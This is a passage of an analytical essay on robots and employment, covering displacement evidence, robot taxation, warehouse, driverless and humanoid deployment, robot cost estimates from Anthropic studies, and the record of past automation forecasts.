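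The evidence on robots is weaker because most of it comes from comparing places. Rourke O'Brien and colleagues found that one more robot per thousand workers in an American area was associated with about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, with drug overdoses among the causes. The supply of opioids also varied from place to place, and its effect is hard to separate from that of robots. Rania Gihleb and colleagues found fewer workplace injuries in American areas that adopted more robots, but more deaths from drugs and alcohol. In Germany, they found less disability and no clear effect on mental health.

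Several studies link automation to votes for the populist right. Massimo Anelli and colleagues found that in 13 western European countries, people more vulnerable to robot adoption were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. They estimated vulnerability from each person's characteristics and region, and did not observe whether a robot had affected the person's job. Carl Benedikt Frey and two coauthors calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 if robot adoption had been slower. The margins were so small that many other small changes could also have changed the result, so the calculation is weak evidence of how much robots matter. The general link between economic losses and populist voting is more credible, because studies of Chinese imports also find it.

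### Fast and slow change

If machines replace people slowly, nobody has to lose a job. Suppose a country has 100,000 lorry drivers, and 4,000 of them retire or change career each year. If robots take over 3,000 driving jobs a year, employers still need to hire 1,000 new drivers. If robots take over 10,000 a year, employers have to lay off about 6,000 people in the first year, who will all be looking for work while nobody is hiring drivers.

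Slow change protects workers only if young people stop entering the occupation, which didn't happen soon enough in handloom weaving. Young people also bear some of the harm because they lose openings that earlier generations had, as happened in German factories.

High average turnover also does little for workers who planned to keep their jobs, as the case of telephone operators shows. Up to 40 percent of operators quit each year, and the company usually spent two or three years preparing an exchange for dial. At the 40 percent rate, not replacing those who quit would have eliminated more than 60 percent of the jobs within two years without layoffs, but the company couldn't go that far because it needed people at the switchboard until the last day. Operators over 25 still suffered most, because they were the ones who would have stayed.

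Adoption across the country was slow. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that AT&T took most of a century to automate one function, telephone operation, with technology developed in the 1880s. Operators' work was connected to nearly everything else AT&T did, so the company couldn't replace them without changing the rest. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden change. But a general-purpose robot is supposed to fit into workplaces built for people, without new equipment or a new layout. If it does, this obstacle will be much smaller.

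### Slowing or taxing automation

*Inefficient Automation*, by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, concludes that a government should slow automation while displaced workers adjust, even if it doesn't care about inequality. These workers need time to find new jobs and can't easily borrow while they look. For a worker who can't pay the rent, money this year is worth far more than the same amount in five years. Firms have no reason to take this into account. They compare this year's costs with later savings at the market interest rate, and so they automate too much. Giving the workers money would be better, but the paper assumes that the government can't do this well enough.

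Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Gradualism*. They argue that gradual change harms fewer people in the short run, so a temporary tax on new technology can be worthwhile, and that the tax should fall as workers move to other jobs. They apply this reasoning to Chinese imports and to machines that replace routine work.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning study a different reason to tax robots, which is that they widen the gap between high and low wages. They assume the government can already tax income but can't tell whose wages are low because of robots. They calculate that the best tax is 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. That is too low to slow adoption much, and they find that it may need to fall as robots spread. The calculation uses American evidence about industrial robots, so the results may not hold for general-purpose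 ones.

The most important objection to slowing automation is the lost output. Suppose national income is 100 a year, of which workers receive 60, and a new robot would displace 2 percent of workers. If each loses 1.4 years' pay, as Davis and von Wachter found for layoffs in better years, they lose about 1.7 in total. If the robot would raise national income by 3 a year, delaying it by a year costs more than the workers would lose, and it would be cheaper to compensate them in full. If the robot is a so-so technology that adds only 0.1 a year, a year's delay is worthwhile if it prevents just 6 percent of the losses. The case for delay is therefore strongest for the robots that contribute least to abundance, but a tax official would have trouble telling the two kinds apart in advance.

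A tax would also fall on robots that displace nobody, such as those that help understaffed Japanese nursing homes. Exempting industries with labour shortages would help, but it would give employers a reason to report shortages instead of raising pay.

Foreign competition is harder to deal with. If one country taxes robots and its neighbours don't, its factories could lose jobs to automated rivals abroad, as firms in France and the Netherlands did when their competitors automated. The owners of the foreign robots would pay no tax to the government that has to support the displaced workers. This applies mainly to traded goods. A robot that cleans offices or stacks supermarket shelves has to be where the work is, so a country could slow its adoption without losing those jobs to foreign competitors.

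## Where robots work today and what they have replaced

Most of the world's robots are still arms in factories, though some robots already clean offices. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number of industrial robots in use reached a record 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year.

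A new robot may replace a worker, fill a job that nobody would take, or do something nobody did before. Often it replaces an old robot. The number of robots in use grew by 9 percent, or about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots must have replaced ones that factories retired.

China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total and 20 percent more than the year before. It accounted for virtually all of the world's growth. The United States installed almost 38,500, 12 percent more than in 2024, but installations fell by 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany.

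Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the federation expects labour shortages to keep driving Chinese demand. That would support Huang's view that robots fill gaps in the workforce. But Chinese car makers installed 38 percent more robots than the year before, and metal and machinery firms installed 44 percent more. A workforce doesn't shrink nearly that fast, so shortages can't explain most of the jump. China also has many unemployed young people, according to The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots*, so its factories may be short only of people who want the work at the pay on offer.

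### What autonomous robots can do

Nearly all of these machines repeat a programmed motion. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, looked instead at robots that perceive their surroundings and decide what to do without human control. They graded 14 tasks by the best robot of any shape that could do each one:

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
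|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Works in the lab with severe limits | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Works reasonably well in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person around a building, delivering food |
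| Full commercial use | Picking and placing varied items in a warehouse, manoeuvring underwater |

Robots do well where small errors don't matter or where the owner can arrange the place around the machine. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course, but an error that size would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to be transfer, the ability to handle objects and places that were not in the robot's training. For example, a robot that can use only one key in one lock has little practical use.

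They worry less about speed because robots, though they typically take three to ten times as long as a person, can work 20 hours a day. The longer hours don't fully make up for the slower pace. At a third of human speed, 20 hours of robot work equals 6.7 hours of a person's, which is not quite one shift, and at a tenth it equals two hours.

The grades may already be too low for some tasks, because progress is fast. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. They beat his test within months. But when the company Physical Intelligence tried tasks from this challenge, its robots succeeded only about 52 percent of the time on average. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites a finding from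 Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at roughly 88 percent of household tasks.

A robot that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time will finish a 40-step chore only 13 percent of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. So an impressive video of one step is weak evidence that the robot can finish the chore.

Companies automate the easiest tasks first, so the tasks robots do today are a biased sample of those they might eventually do. Success in warehouses therefore doesn't mean robots will soon succeed in kitchens, and a small effect on employment so far doesn't mean the effect will stay small once robots can do harder tasks.

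### Warehouses

Amazon has more than a million robots, most of them with limited autonomy. Many carry shelves to a person who picks out the goods, so the person doesn't have to walk to the shelves. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva, which made the first of these shelf-carrying robots, and it ended that year with fewer than 90,000 employees. By the end of 2024 it had about 1.5 million employees, because it grew so fast that it needed far more people for the work the robots didn't do. But, as with the Dutch firms that adopted robots, Amazon's headcount leaves out any jobs lost at competitors.

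Newer machines take over the picking too. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and a person steps in when it fails. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots are more than 99 percent reliable, and perhaps 99.9 percent. The difference matters a lot for jobs. If a robot handles 300 items an hour and a person needs two minutes to sort out each failure, one person can look after ten robots at 99 percent reliability and a hundred at 99.9 percent.

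In October 2025 The New York Times reported that, according to internal documents, Amazon's robotics team aimed to automate 75 percent of the company's operations. The team expected robots to let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives had also told the board that Amazon could sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to its American workforce, then almost 1.2 million people. That would avoid more than 600,000 hires.

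Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view rather than its overall hiring strategy. That may well be right, since teams inside companies often promise more than they deliver. Amazon also pointed out that it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, but temporary hiring in one winter has little bearing on how many people it will need in 2033.

Amazon may be able to carry out the plan without layoffs. The same newspaper reported in 2021 that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150 percent a year, so the company could shrink its workforce quickly just by not replacing people who leave. The losers would be people who would have applied for those jobs, and no statistic identifies them. The 600,000 figure probably overstates the number of jobs lost, because it assumes that Amazon would have sold just as much without the robots. Delivery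 would have cost more without them, and customers would probably have bought less.

Other warehouse robots are hard to classify too. Stretch, made by Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers for the clothing company Gap, apparently faster than people, but an employee still has to bring it to the right place. Unloading is exhausting work that many people don't want, so Stretch may be filling vacancies as well as replacing workers. At the largest warehouse of the office-supplies company Staples Canada, robots replaced conveyor belts.

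### Driving and delivery

Driverless vehicles do work that people used to do. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gives more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week. Waymo paused freeway rides that month after several of its cars entered a construction closure in California, but continued service on city streets. If a full-time driver gives about 80 rides a week, Waymo's cars do the work of more than 6,000 drivers. Without Waymo, though, people would have made some of those trips in their own cars or not at all.

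As at Amazon, workers can be worse off even if nobody loses a job. Most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed, so competition from robots would mean longer waits between passengers and lower earnings. The nearest precedent is the arrival of Uber. In a 2018 study, Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey found that taxi drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent in American cities that Uber entered, compared with cities it hadn't reached, although the number of taxi drivers didn't fall. Uber also created work for many new drivers, which Waymo won't do.

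Driverless lorries are at an earlier stage. *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) notes that they now operate on American highways. One operator, Aurora, began running lorries with nobody at the wheel between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab because the lorry's manufacturer asked it to. While the observer is there, automating the driving saves no wages.

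Mines are much further along. Caterpillar and Komatsu have supplied thousands of autonomous trucks, which haul rock in remote areas with very little human oversight. Drivers used to do this job, and they were among the most expensive to employ and the hardest to find, because remote mines often have to fly workers in and house them.

Delivery robots work only in small zones. Uber Eats has used wheeled robots in parts of Japan for about two years, and the drone company Zipline delivers food in Dallas. The wheeled robots travel at about 7 kilometres an hour and sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road. Delivery robots compete with couriers, whom companies usually pay by the delivery, so couriers would again lose deliveries rather than be laid off.

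Inspection robots come closest to doing new work. The Hydrus, an underwater robot, costs $45,000, while rival machines cost over $1 million. It can film pipes and cables that would otherwise need a diver or a remotely operated vehicle. Some divers may lose work, but at that price owners can also afford to check pipes they would otherwise have left unchecked. The clearest example of new work is Ingenuity, a small NASA helicopter that flew 72 times on Mars. It replaced no workers, but it is weak evidence for a theory of mass employment.

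### Humanoids

Most humanoid robots aren't doing paid work that a person used to do. China shipped more than 97 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Black. The Economist estimates that up to 70 percent of those made in China in that period, around 13,000 machines, may have gone to data-training centres. That implies China made about 18,600, leaving about 5,600 for every other use. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026) cites another Economist estimate that about 60 percent of humanoids are used for data collection, research or entertainment.

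Robot training data are scarce, so people in training centres usually steer a robot through a task hundreds of times to produce them. Language models learn from trillions of fragments of text, while one of the big shared robot collections holds about a million recorded attempts at tasks (Stanford Emerging Technology Review, 2026). For now, then, a typical new humanoid takes up a worker's time instead of replacing a worker.

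About four-fifths of the Chinese centres have state backing. Local governments buy the robots, often from manufacturers in their own area, and sell the data back to the companies. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of demand for the robots' labour.

The Chinese robot maker UBTECH says it sent more than 1,000 humanoids to factories in 2025, according to Briefly's *Humanoid robots step up their game*, but the number delivered doesn't show how much work they do. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims they match human speed with 99 percent reliability. This is impressive because the connectors hang on floppy cables, which are notoriously difficult for robots to handle. If the claim is right, these robots are doing a production worker's task.

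The best American evidence comes from Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid robot called Digit and went public in November 2026. Its filings show contracts worth $300 million for 1,000 robots, each at $100,000 a year for three years. Alexander reports that the customers include Amazon, the warehouse operator GXO and Toyota's Canadian factories. Black points out that the annual fee is less than the $125,000 cost of materials for the previous model. The full three-year fee of $300,000 is well above that, though it also has to cover repairs and support. More importantly, the new robots don't reach customers until the first half of 2027, so the 1,000 robots are on order but not yet at work.

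Earlier Digits have done only a little real work. They had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic warehouse boxes) at GXO by April 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. If a full-time employee moved 200 an hour, that would take about three months. Figure, a Californian company, said in November 2025 that its humanoids had spent 1,250 hours loading metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, or about seven months of 40-hour weeks. Tesla says it has begun producing Optimus on a former car line in Fremont, California, but that doesn't show that Optimus can do a job.

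Black writes that humanoids in videos are usually either remotely controlled by a hidden person or running a fixed program. Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid from 1X, has watered plants on video, but apparently not on its own. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses, but people had to take over by remote control in many unusual situations.

If each remote-controlled robot needs its own operator, the robots save no labour, but they let employers move the job to a country with lower wages. A cleaner in Chicago could lose work to an operator in Manila, even though the robot can't clean anything by itself. Automation saves labour only once it lets one operator handle several robots.

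Trade policy also gives American workers some temporary protection. According to Black, the Federal Communications Commission has added Chinese robots to its import ban list, so Americans can't easily buy the machines that dominate the market.

### The home

The home is the best test of whether robots can add output without taking jobs, because most housework is unpaid. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) suggests that humanoids may enter homes first. The magazine's cover article that week predicts that they will enter the American market in five to 15 years, according to PCh24.pl's *Za 5-15 lat na rynek wejdą domowe roboty?* (2026). It cites a 72 percent fall in the average price of Chinese humanoids over two years.

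Candelon and Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, expect robots to handle parts on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves within five and provide general help at home in 10 to 15. Asséo helps to sell robots in Europe for AGIBOT, a Chinese maker, so he has no obvious reason to understate their prospects. In Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025), the chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics is more doubtful, saying he isn't sure that home humanoids are "a thing in the foreseeable future". Hacking is another concern, since a household robot has cameras, microphones and enough strength to do damage.

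Homes are harder for robots than factories because every home is different and the objects keep moving. But a home robot can work more slowly, since one that takes half an hour to fold the washing while its owner is out still saves the owner time. It also works fewer hours, so its parts can last longer. Life.ru reports that Reflex Robotics is trying to build joints that survive 20 million bends. At one bend a second, such a joint would last about nine months in a factory robot that works 20 hours a day, but more than seven years in a home robot that works two. So households could buy robots before factories do, even if robots work reliably in factories first.

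English (2026) argues in *We Need Rosie from the Jetsons, Not Another Chatbot* that the most valuable inventions are machines that replace unpaid work. He writes that washing machines, refrigerators and vacuum cleaners freed enormous amounts of time, and that women spent many of those hours in paid jobs. He accepts that education and changing attitudes mattered too.

History supports the hopeful part of this argument less well than English suggests. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that American women aged 25 to 54 spent only about six hours a week less on housework in 1965 than in 1900, although most of these appliances had arrived by then. Families used much of the time saved to have cleaner clothes and better meals. Women's housework fell by another 12 hours a week by 2005, after many more women had taken paid jobs, while men did more housework. A robot that did the whole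 chore could save more time than a washing machine, which still leaves somebody to sort, hang and fold, but people might also use the robot to have more ironing done.

Suppose 100 households get a robot. Ninety of them did all their own housework, and each saves ten hours a week. The other ten each stop paying a cleaner for three hours a week. The robots save 900 hours of unpaid work a week and remove 30 hours of paid work, less than one full-time job. But the first buyers will probably be wealthier and so more likely to have a cleaner. If half of the 100 households had one, cleaners would lose 150 hours a week, or almost four full-time jobs. Neo rents for $500 a month, about the price of three hours of cleaning a week at $40 an hour, so a robot that worked well would compete directly with cleaners.

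Official statistics would make replacing cleaners with household robots look worse than it is. National income includes a cleaner's pay but not the value of an evening that a parent no longer spends on laundry, so the figures would include the lost pay but leave out most of the gain. Even so, other people's free time would not make up for the cleaner's lost income.

Robots would also use skills learned at home in places where all the work is paid. A robot that can make a bed in an unfamiliar house can probably make one in a hotel, where the rooms are nearly identical. Robots already do some commercial laundry. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, though no robot yet folds the full range of clothes commercially. Paid laundry workers may therefore face competition before households get much help.

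Carers' jobs are safer for now, because washing or lifting a frail person demands careful control of force, and a mistake can injure someone. None of the 14 tasks in the Epoch AI review involves handling a person's body. The closest is carrying someone around a building, which machines such as self-driving wheelchairs are still only doing in pilots. A household robot could still take over the cooking, cleaning and laundry that fill much of a home carer's visit. That would give carers more time for the people they look after in places where carers are scarce, such as Japan, but it could just as easily mean shorter visits where families or governments pay by the hour.

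## Robot costs, forecasts and what economists expect

A robot that can make a hotel bed won't replace a housekeeper unless it also costs less. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff try to measure both what robots can do and what they cost across the American economy in *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude.

### What robots can do and what they can do cheaply

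The study covers about 19,000 tasks in about 900 occupations. The researchers used Claude to estimate how much time workers spend on each task, whether existing robots can do it, and where robots can do it: only in a place built for robots, such as an assembly line; in a fairly orderly place that people share, such as a warehouse; or in an unpredictable place, such as a street. They then weighted the tasks by working time and by the number of people in each occupation.

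The last column of this table assumes roughly 160 million American workers:

| Kind of work | Share of all working time | Equivalent in workers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 46% | 74 million |
| Physical tasks robots can do in at least one setting | 34% | 54 million |
| Tasks robots can do more cheaply than people | 0.3% | 0.5 million |

Robots can do 74 percent of physical work, but mostly in limited settings. Nakamura (2026) explains in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese article on the study, that it compares costs by adding up the yearly cost of buying, installing, maintaining, powering and supervising enough robots to do one person's work. Packing compares well on cost, and robots can do 97 percent of a packer's tasks. Welding compares badly, although robots have welded for decades, because someone also has to move the large parts, climb ladders and check the finished work. Automating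 all of that would cost about five times as much as the welder, 최 (2026) reports from South Korea in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*.

These figures are an AI model's estimates, not workplace measurements. Nakamura notes that Claude sometimes inferred what robots can do from examples of similar tasks. The 34 percent figure deserves particular caution because a robot that does a task in a specially built test area may be useless in the building where people do it now.

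The 0.3 percent figure leaves out most of the work that robots have already taken over, because the study counts the hours people still work. Where robots were clearly cheaper, as in welding car bodies, many firms bought them years ago. The remaining 0.3 percent is work that robots have only just become cheap enough to do or that firms haven't yet automated. The share could therefore stay small for decades even as robots steadily replaced people, if firms bought robots soon after they became worthwhile.

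"Exposure" in this study means the share of a job's tasks that robots can do. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, use the word more loosely. They had a language model rate how closely each of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as finger dexterity. They then scored 774 occupations by how much each ability matters in them. The scores don't account for how good or expensive today's robots are, so sewing-machine operators and airline pilots both rank among the 20 most exposed occupations. Sartor and colleagues call their measure an upper bound on where robots could affect work.

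In both studies, the jobs that robots could do tend to pay less and require less education, the reverse of the usual finding for language models. If robots displace these workers, many will have little saved to live on while they look for other work.

### Testing the 40-year forecast

Anthropic calculates that if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10 percent of work. The past trend is a fall of about 3 percent a year. Over 40 years that comes to 70 percent, since 0.97 multiplied by itself 40 times is about 0.30. The forecast is really that robots must become about 70 percent cheaper, and the date depends on how fast that happens:

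| Yearly fall in price | Years until robots are 70 percent cheaper |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40 |
| 5% | 24 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 15% | 7.5 |

At 10 percent a year, someone who is 50 today could still be working when robots reach the 10 percent share.

Graetz and Michaels report that the price of an industrial robot roughly halved in six rich countries between 1990 and 2005, a fall of 4.5 percent a year. Robots also improved over that period, so the quality-adjusted price fell further, by about four-fifths, or 10 percent a year.

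Humanoid prices have fallen much faster. The average price of Chinese humanoids fell 72 percent in two years, according to The Economist, a drop that would take 40 years on Anthropic's trend. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) reports that the cheapest full-size models now sell for well under $20,000, though high-end industrial ones still cost hundreds of thousands. Part of the drop in the average probably reflects a shift towards smaller and simpler machines. And since most humanoids don't yet do paid work, their low prices don't mean that robot labour has become cheap. The Stanford report that Ticong describes found that makers usually present their milestones "in the future tense" and rarely offer verified data from real use.

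Forecasters often predict prices using a learning curve, in which a product gets cheaper by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Solar panels get about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies that rate to humanoids. It assumes makers have produced 100,000 so far and calculates that humanoids would be about 97.5 percent cheaper by the time output reached a billion a year. A 70 percent fall would take about five and a half doublings, or 4.4 million robots in total.

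At the same learning rate, a fall of 3 percent a year corresponds to cumulative production doubling about every seven years, which is roughly how long the number of industrial robots in use has taken to double. So the slow trend may partly reflect slow growth in production. If it does, a boom in humanoids would speed up the decline. But nobody knows the learning rate for humanoids. Motors and batteries are already mass-produced for other products, so making more humanoids may not cut the cost of those parts much.

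### What an hour of robot work costs

Employers care more about the cost of a robot's work than about the robot's price. *Models Matter* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for a small robotic assembly arm. The arm cost $30,000 in 2022, and mounting, safety documents, tooling and cabling bring the full system to about $60,000. Electricity adds about $800 over its life. At the stated power use and electricity price, that implies a life of 20,000 hours, so the arm costs about $3 an hour.

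Running for 24 hours, the arm does about 75 percent of what a person does in an eight-hour shift. The employer therefore pays $73 for six hours' worth of human work, or about $12 an hour.

Maintenance and supervision add to this cost. Yearly maintenance for a service robot typically costs 10 to 20 percent of its purchase price, according to figures in *CostNav* (2025), and would add about $2. If a technician paid $25 an hour looks after ten arms, supervision costs $2.50 per hour of robot time. The arm takes four hours to do one hour of human work, so supervision adds $10. The total is about $24 per hour of human work, close to what an American employer might pay a person to do the job.

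If the whole system becomes 70 percent cheaper, the total falls only to about $14, because the technician costs as much as before. If better software doubles the arm's speed, the total halves to $12 at the same arm price. At the original speed, software that let the technician look after 20 arms instead of ten would save $5. A forecast based on robot prices leaves out these two improvements, which are among the most important and depend heavily on AI.

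This makes Anthropic's 40 years look more like a slow case than a central estimate. Nakamura reports that the study also models faster progress, but all its calculations hold wages and the content of jobs fixed. If real wages rose 1 percent a year and everything else stayed the same, the wait would shrink from 40 years to about 30. If robots instead began to hold wages down, as the wage ceiling implies, people would stay competitive for longer.

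Some evidence also supports the slow case. Choi reports that a further 20 percent fall in robot prices would raise the share of work that robots do more cheaply than people only from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. If prices fell 3 percent a year, that would take about seven years. Robots cost five times as much as people for welders' work, so their cost would have to fall by 80 percent to match. That would take 53 years at 3 percent a year, or 15 years at 10 percent.

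### What else holds robots back

Installing and programming a robot often costs more than buying it, and Sartor and colleagues add that the work takes time. Unless general-purpose robots change this, cheaper hardware will help less than the price trend suggests.

Robots' skills are improving slowly by Anthropic's measure. Each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, they would need 34 years to master half of the remaining work, which includes most of nursing and general repair. But that pace dates from a period when engineers had to program most robots by hand.

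Batteries limit how long walking robots can work. Four-legged models cost $30,000 to $90,000 in 2025 and run for 90 minutes to six hours on a charge, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026). My arm example wouldn't apply to them, because they couldn't run for 24 hours without stopping to charge.

A robot may take years to spread even if it costs less than a worker. Regulators may forbid some uses, and customers may prefer a person. Firms also take time to reorganise around a new machine, as AT&T did with dial telephones.

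### Fifty years of exposed jobs

Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, jobs with more tasks that robots can do have lost more pay and employment than other jobs. This correlation fits the critics' case but doesn't show that robots caused the losses.

There were very few robots for most of that time. The study rates jobs by what robots can do now, so it can count a job as highly exposed in 1980 even though no robot could do any of it then. Workers in the exposed jobs were also more often men without degrees, and over those decades American unions weakened, factories faced more foreign competition, and employers came to want more graduates. Any of these changes could have reduced pay in the same jobs.

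Simple, repetitive work is also easier both to automate and to move abroad. In a simple comparison of exposed jobs with other jobs, a factory job that moved to Mexico in 1995 would look like a job lost to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo used European data to help guard against this error, so their study remains much better evidence of what robots did.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, from September 2026, covers the whole economy rather than single tasks. It uses a model built by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, it divides work into tasks, which AI can help with, take over, leave unchanged or create. The outcome depends on how capable AI becomes, how widely firms use it, how much it does on its own, how much more productive it makes people, and how quickly displaced workers find other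 jobs.

In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the substantial one, it can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, though people still do most of that work without it. In the extreme one, it does nearly all knowledge work on its own, and the economy's growth rate reaches 15 percent a year. The last column multiplies output by the labour share:

| Scenario | US output in 2030, compared with no AI | Labour share | Total labour income |
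|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion |
| Extreme | +32.4% | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion |

Without AI, labour income would be about $20.1 trillion. In the extreme scenario, the country produces almost $11 trillion more, but workers as a group get essentially none of the increase. The model allows for new tasks, but this scenario assumes AI creates almost none for knowledge workers.

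People outside knowledge work do well in all three scenarios. For example, if AI speeds up design and permitting, builders can start more projects, and construction workers' pay rises. Knowledge workers' pay is roughly flat in the substantial scenario and falls by more than 10 percent in the extreme one. Some programmers and call-centre staff have to become electricians or nurses.

Workers can turn to physical work in this model because its scenarios leave out highly capable robots. That omission is mostly reasonable for 2030. If wages for physical work rose by 25 percent, the effect on an employer's choice between people and robots would be the same as a 20 percent cut in the cost of robots. If 최's figure for a price cut is a fair guide, robots would then be cheaper than people for only about 0.8 percent of work.

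The omission is hardest to defend in the extreme scenario, which probably requires AI that improves itself. Such AI would surely be used to improve robots too, and faster software can halve the cost of a robot arm's work without any change to the arm. Electricians would then keep their higher pay only until robots could do their work, much like the inspectors in Restrepo's research on bottlenecks.

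The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also projects that demand for electricians, home care aides and cooks will grow through 2035, according to Nordqvist's *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (2026). Nordqvist thinks software will take over these workers' paperwork and planning long before robots can do the rest of their work.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the most famous forecast of this kind, that 47 percent of American jobs are at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether machines could fully take over each of 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended those judgements to 702. An occupation counted as high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70 percent. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs could be automated, perhaps within a decade or two.

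Ten years later, about 17 million more people were employed in the United States, and unemployment had fallen from 7.4 percent to 3.6 percent. Restaurant cooks had a risk score of 96 percent, but their number grew by roughly a third. Writers and authors scored about 4 percent, but language models could write passable articles before any robot could run a restaurant kitchen.

In their defense, Frey and Osborne estimated what machines would be able to do, not how many jobs would disappear. But most people who quote their figure ignore the difference. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* still cited it in 2026 as the share of employment at high risk.

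Small changes in method also produce very different figures. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the American share at 9 percent. They started from the same occupational scores but accounted for differences in what people with the same job title do. For example, a bookkeeper who spends half the week talking to clients is harder to replace than one who never talks to them.

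The risk scores were more useful for ranking jobs than for predicting how many would be lost. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez, at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, checked a later version of the scores against employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by about 6 percent in the high-risk occupations and 18 percent in the low-risk ones.

Forecasts of offshoring were wrong in a similar way. A well-known 2009 study, described by IBTimes UK, found that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, employment figures showed no sign of such a shift. Language models are also used for less than they could do. In a 2026 study, Anthropic found that they could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while people were using Claude for 33 percent.

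Forecasts of the number of robots can also be wrong. In 2019 the consultancy Oxford Economics warned that robots could displace up to 20 million factory jobs worldwide by 2030, and expected as many as 20 million robots by then. Factories had 5 million robots in 2025. If that number keeps growing by 9 percent a year, it will reach 7.7 million in 2030.

All these errors are in the same direction, but they, like the older predictions of mass unemployment, are weak evidence about machines that can do things earlier machines couldn't.

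### What economists expect

Economists have been less alarmed than one might expect from the job-risk figures, but never unanimous. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls a panel of prominent economists. In 2014 most of them agreed that automation had not reduced American employment in the past. In 2017 the center asked whether robots and AI would substantially increase long-term unemployment in rich countries if training and labour-market institutions stayed the same. More agreed than disagreed, and many were uncertain. Many more agreed that the benefits would be large enough to compensate the losers.

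Press coverage in 2026 described growing concern among economists. They no longer dismiss the threat to jobs, according to the headline of the Oman Observer article in which Martha Gimbel asked how painful the transition would be. But this new concern is mainly about software. An economist who now worries about junior programmers may still think cooks and plumbers are safe for decades.

The economists who reviewed the scenarios for 2030, including Acemoglu, Autor and Restrepo, disagreed widely. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already happening. More than one argued that AI could speed up technological progress more than the model allows. Anthropic doesn't say who held which view.

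Much of this disagreement may be about technology rather than economics. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with Anthropic's staff. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The survey wasn't about robots and didn't cover economists as a group, but economists probably differ for similar reasons, with those who expect a robot plumber in ten years worrying more than those who expect one in fifty.

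Jed Kolko of the Peterson Institute for International Economics considers the important questions about AI and work "still unanswered", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper itself calls economists and other researchers "terrible" at predicting how technology will affect workers.

There is good reason to distrust economists' predictions of when robots will be able to do most physical work. People get better at forecasting when they make many similar predictions and find out which were right, as weather forecasters do, but no economist has lived through the arrival of such a robot. Training in economics also doesn't help much with judging how soon a robot will be able to wire a house. Roboticists know more about that, though many of them work for companies that sell robots.

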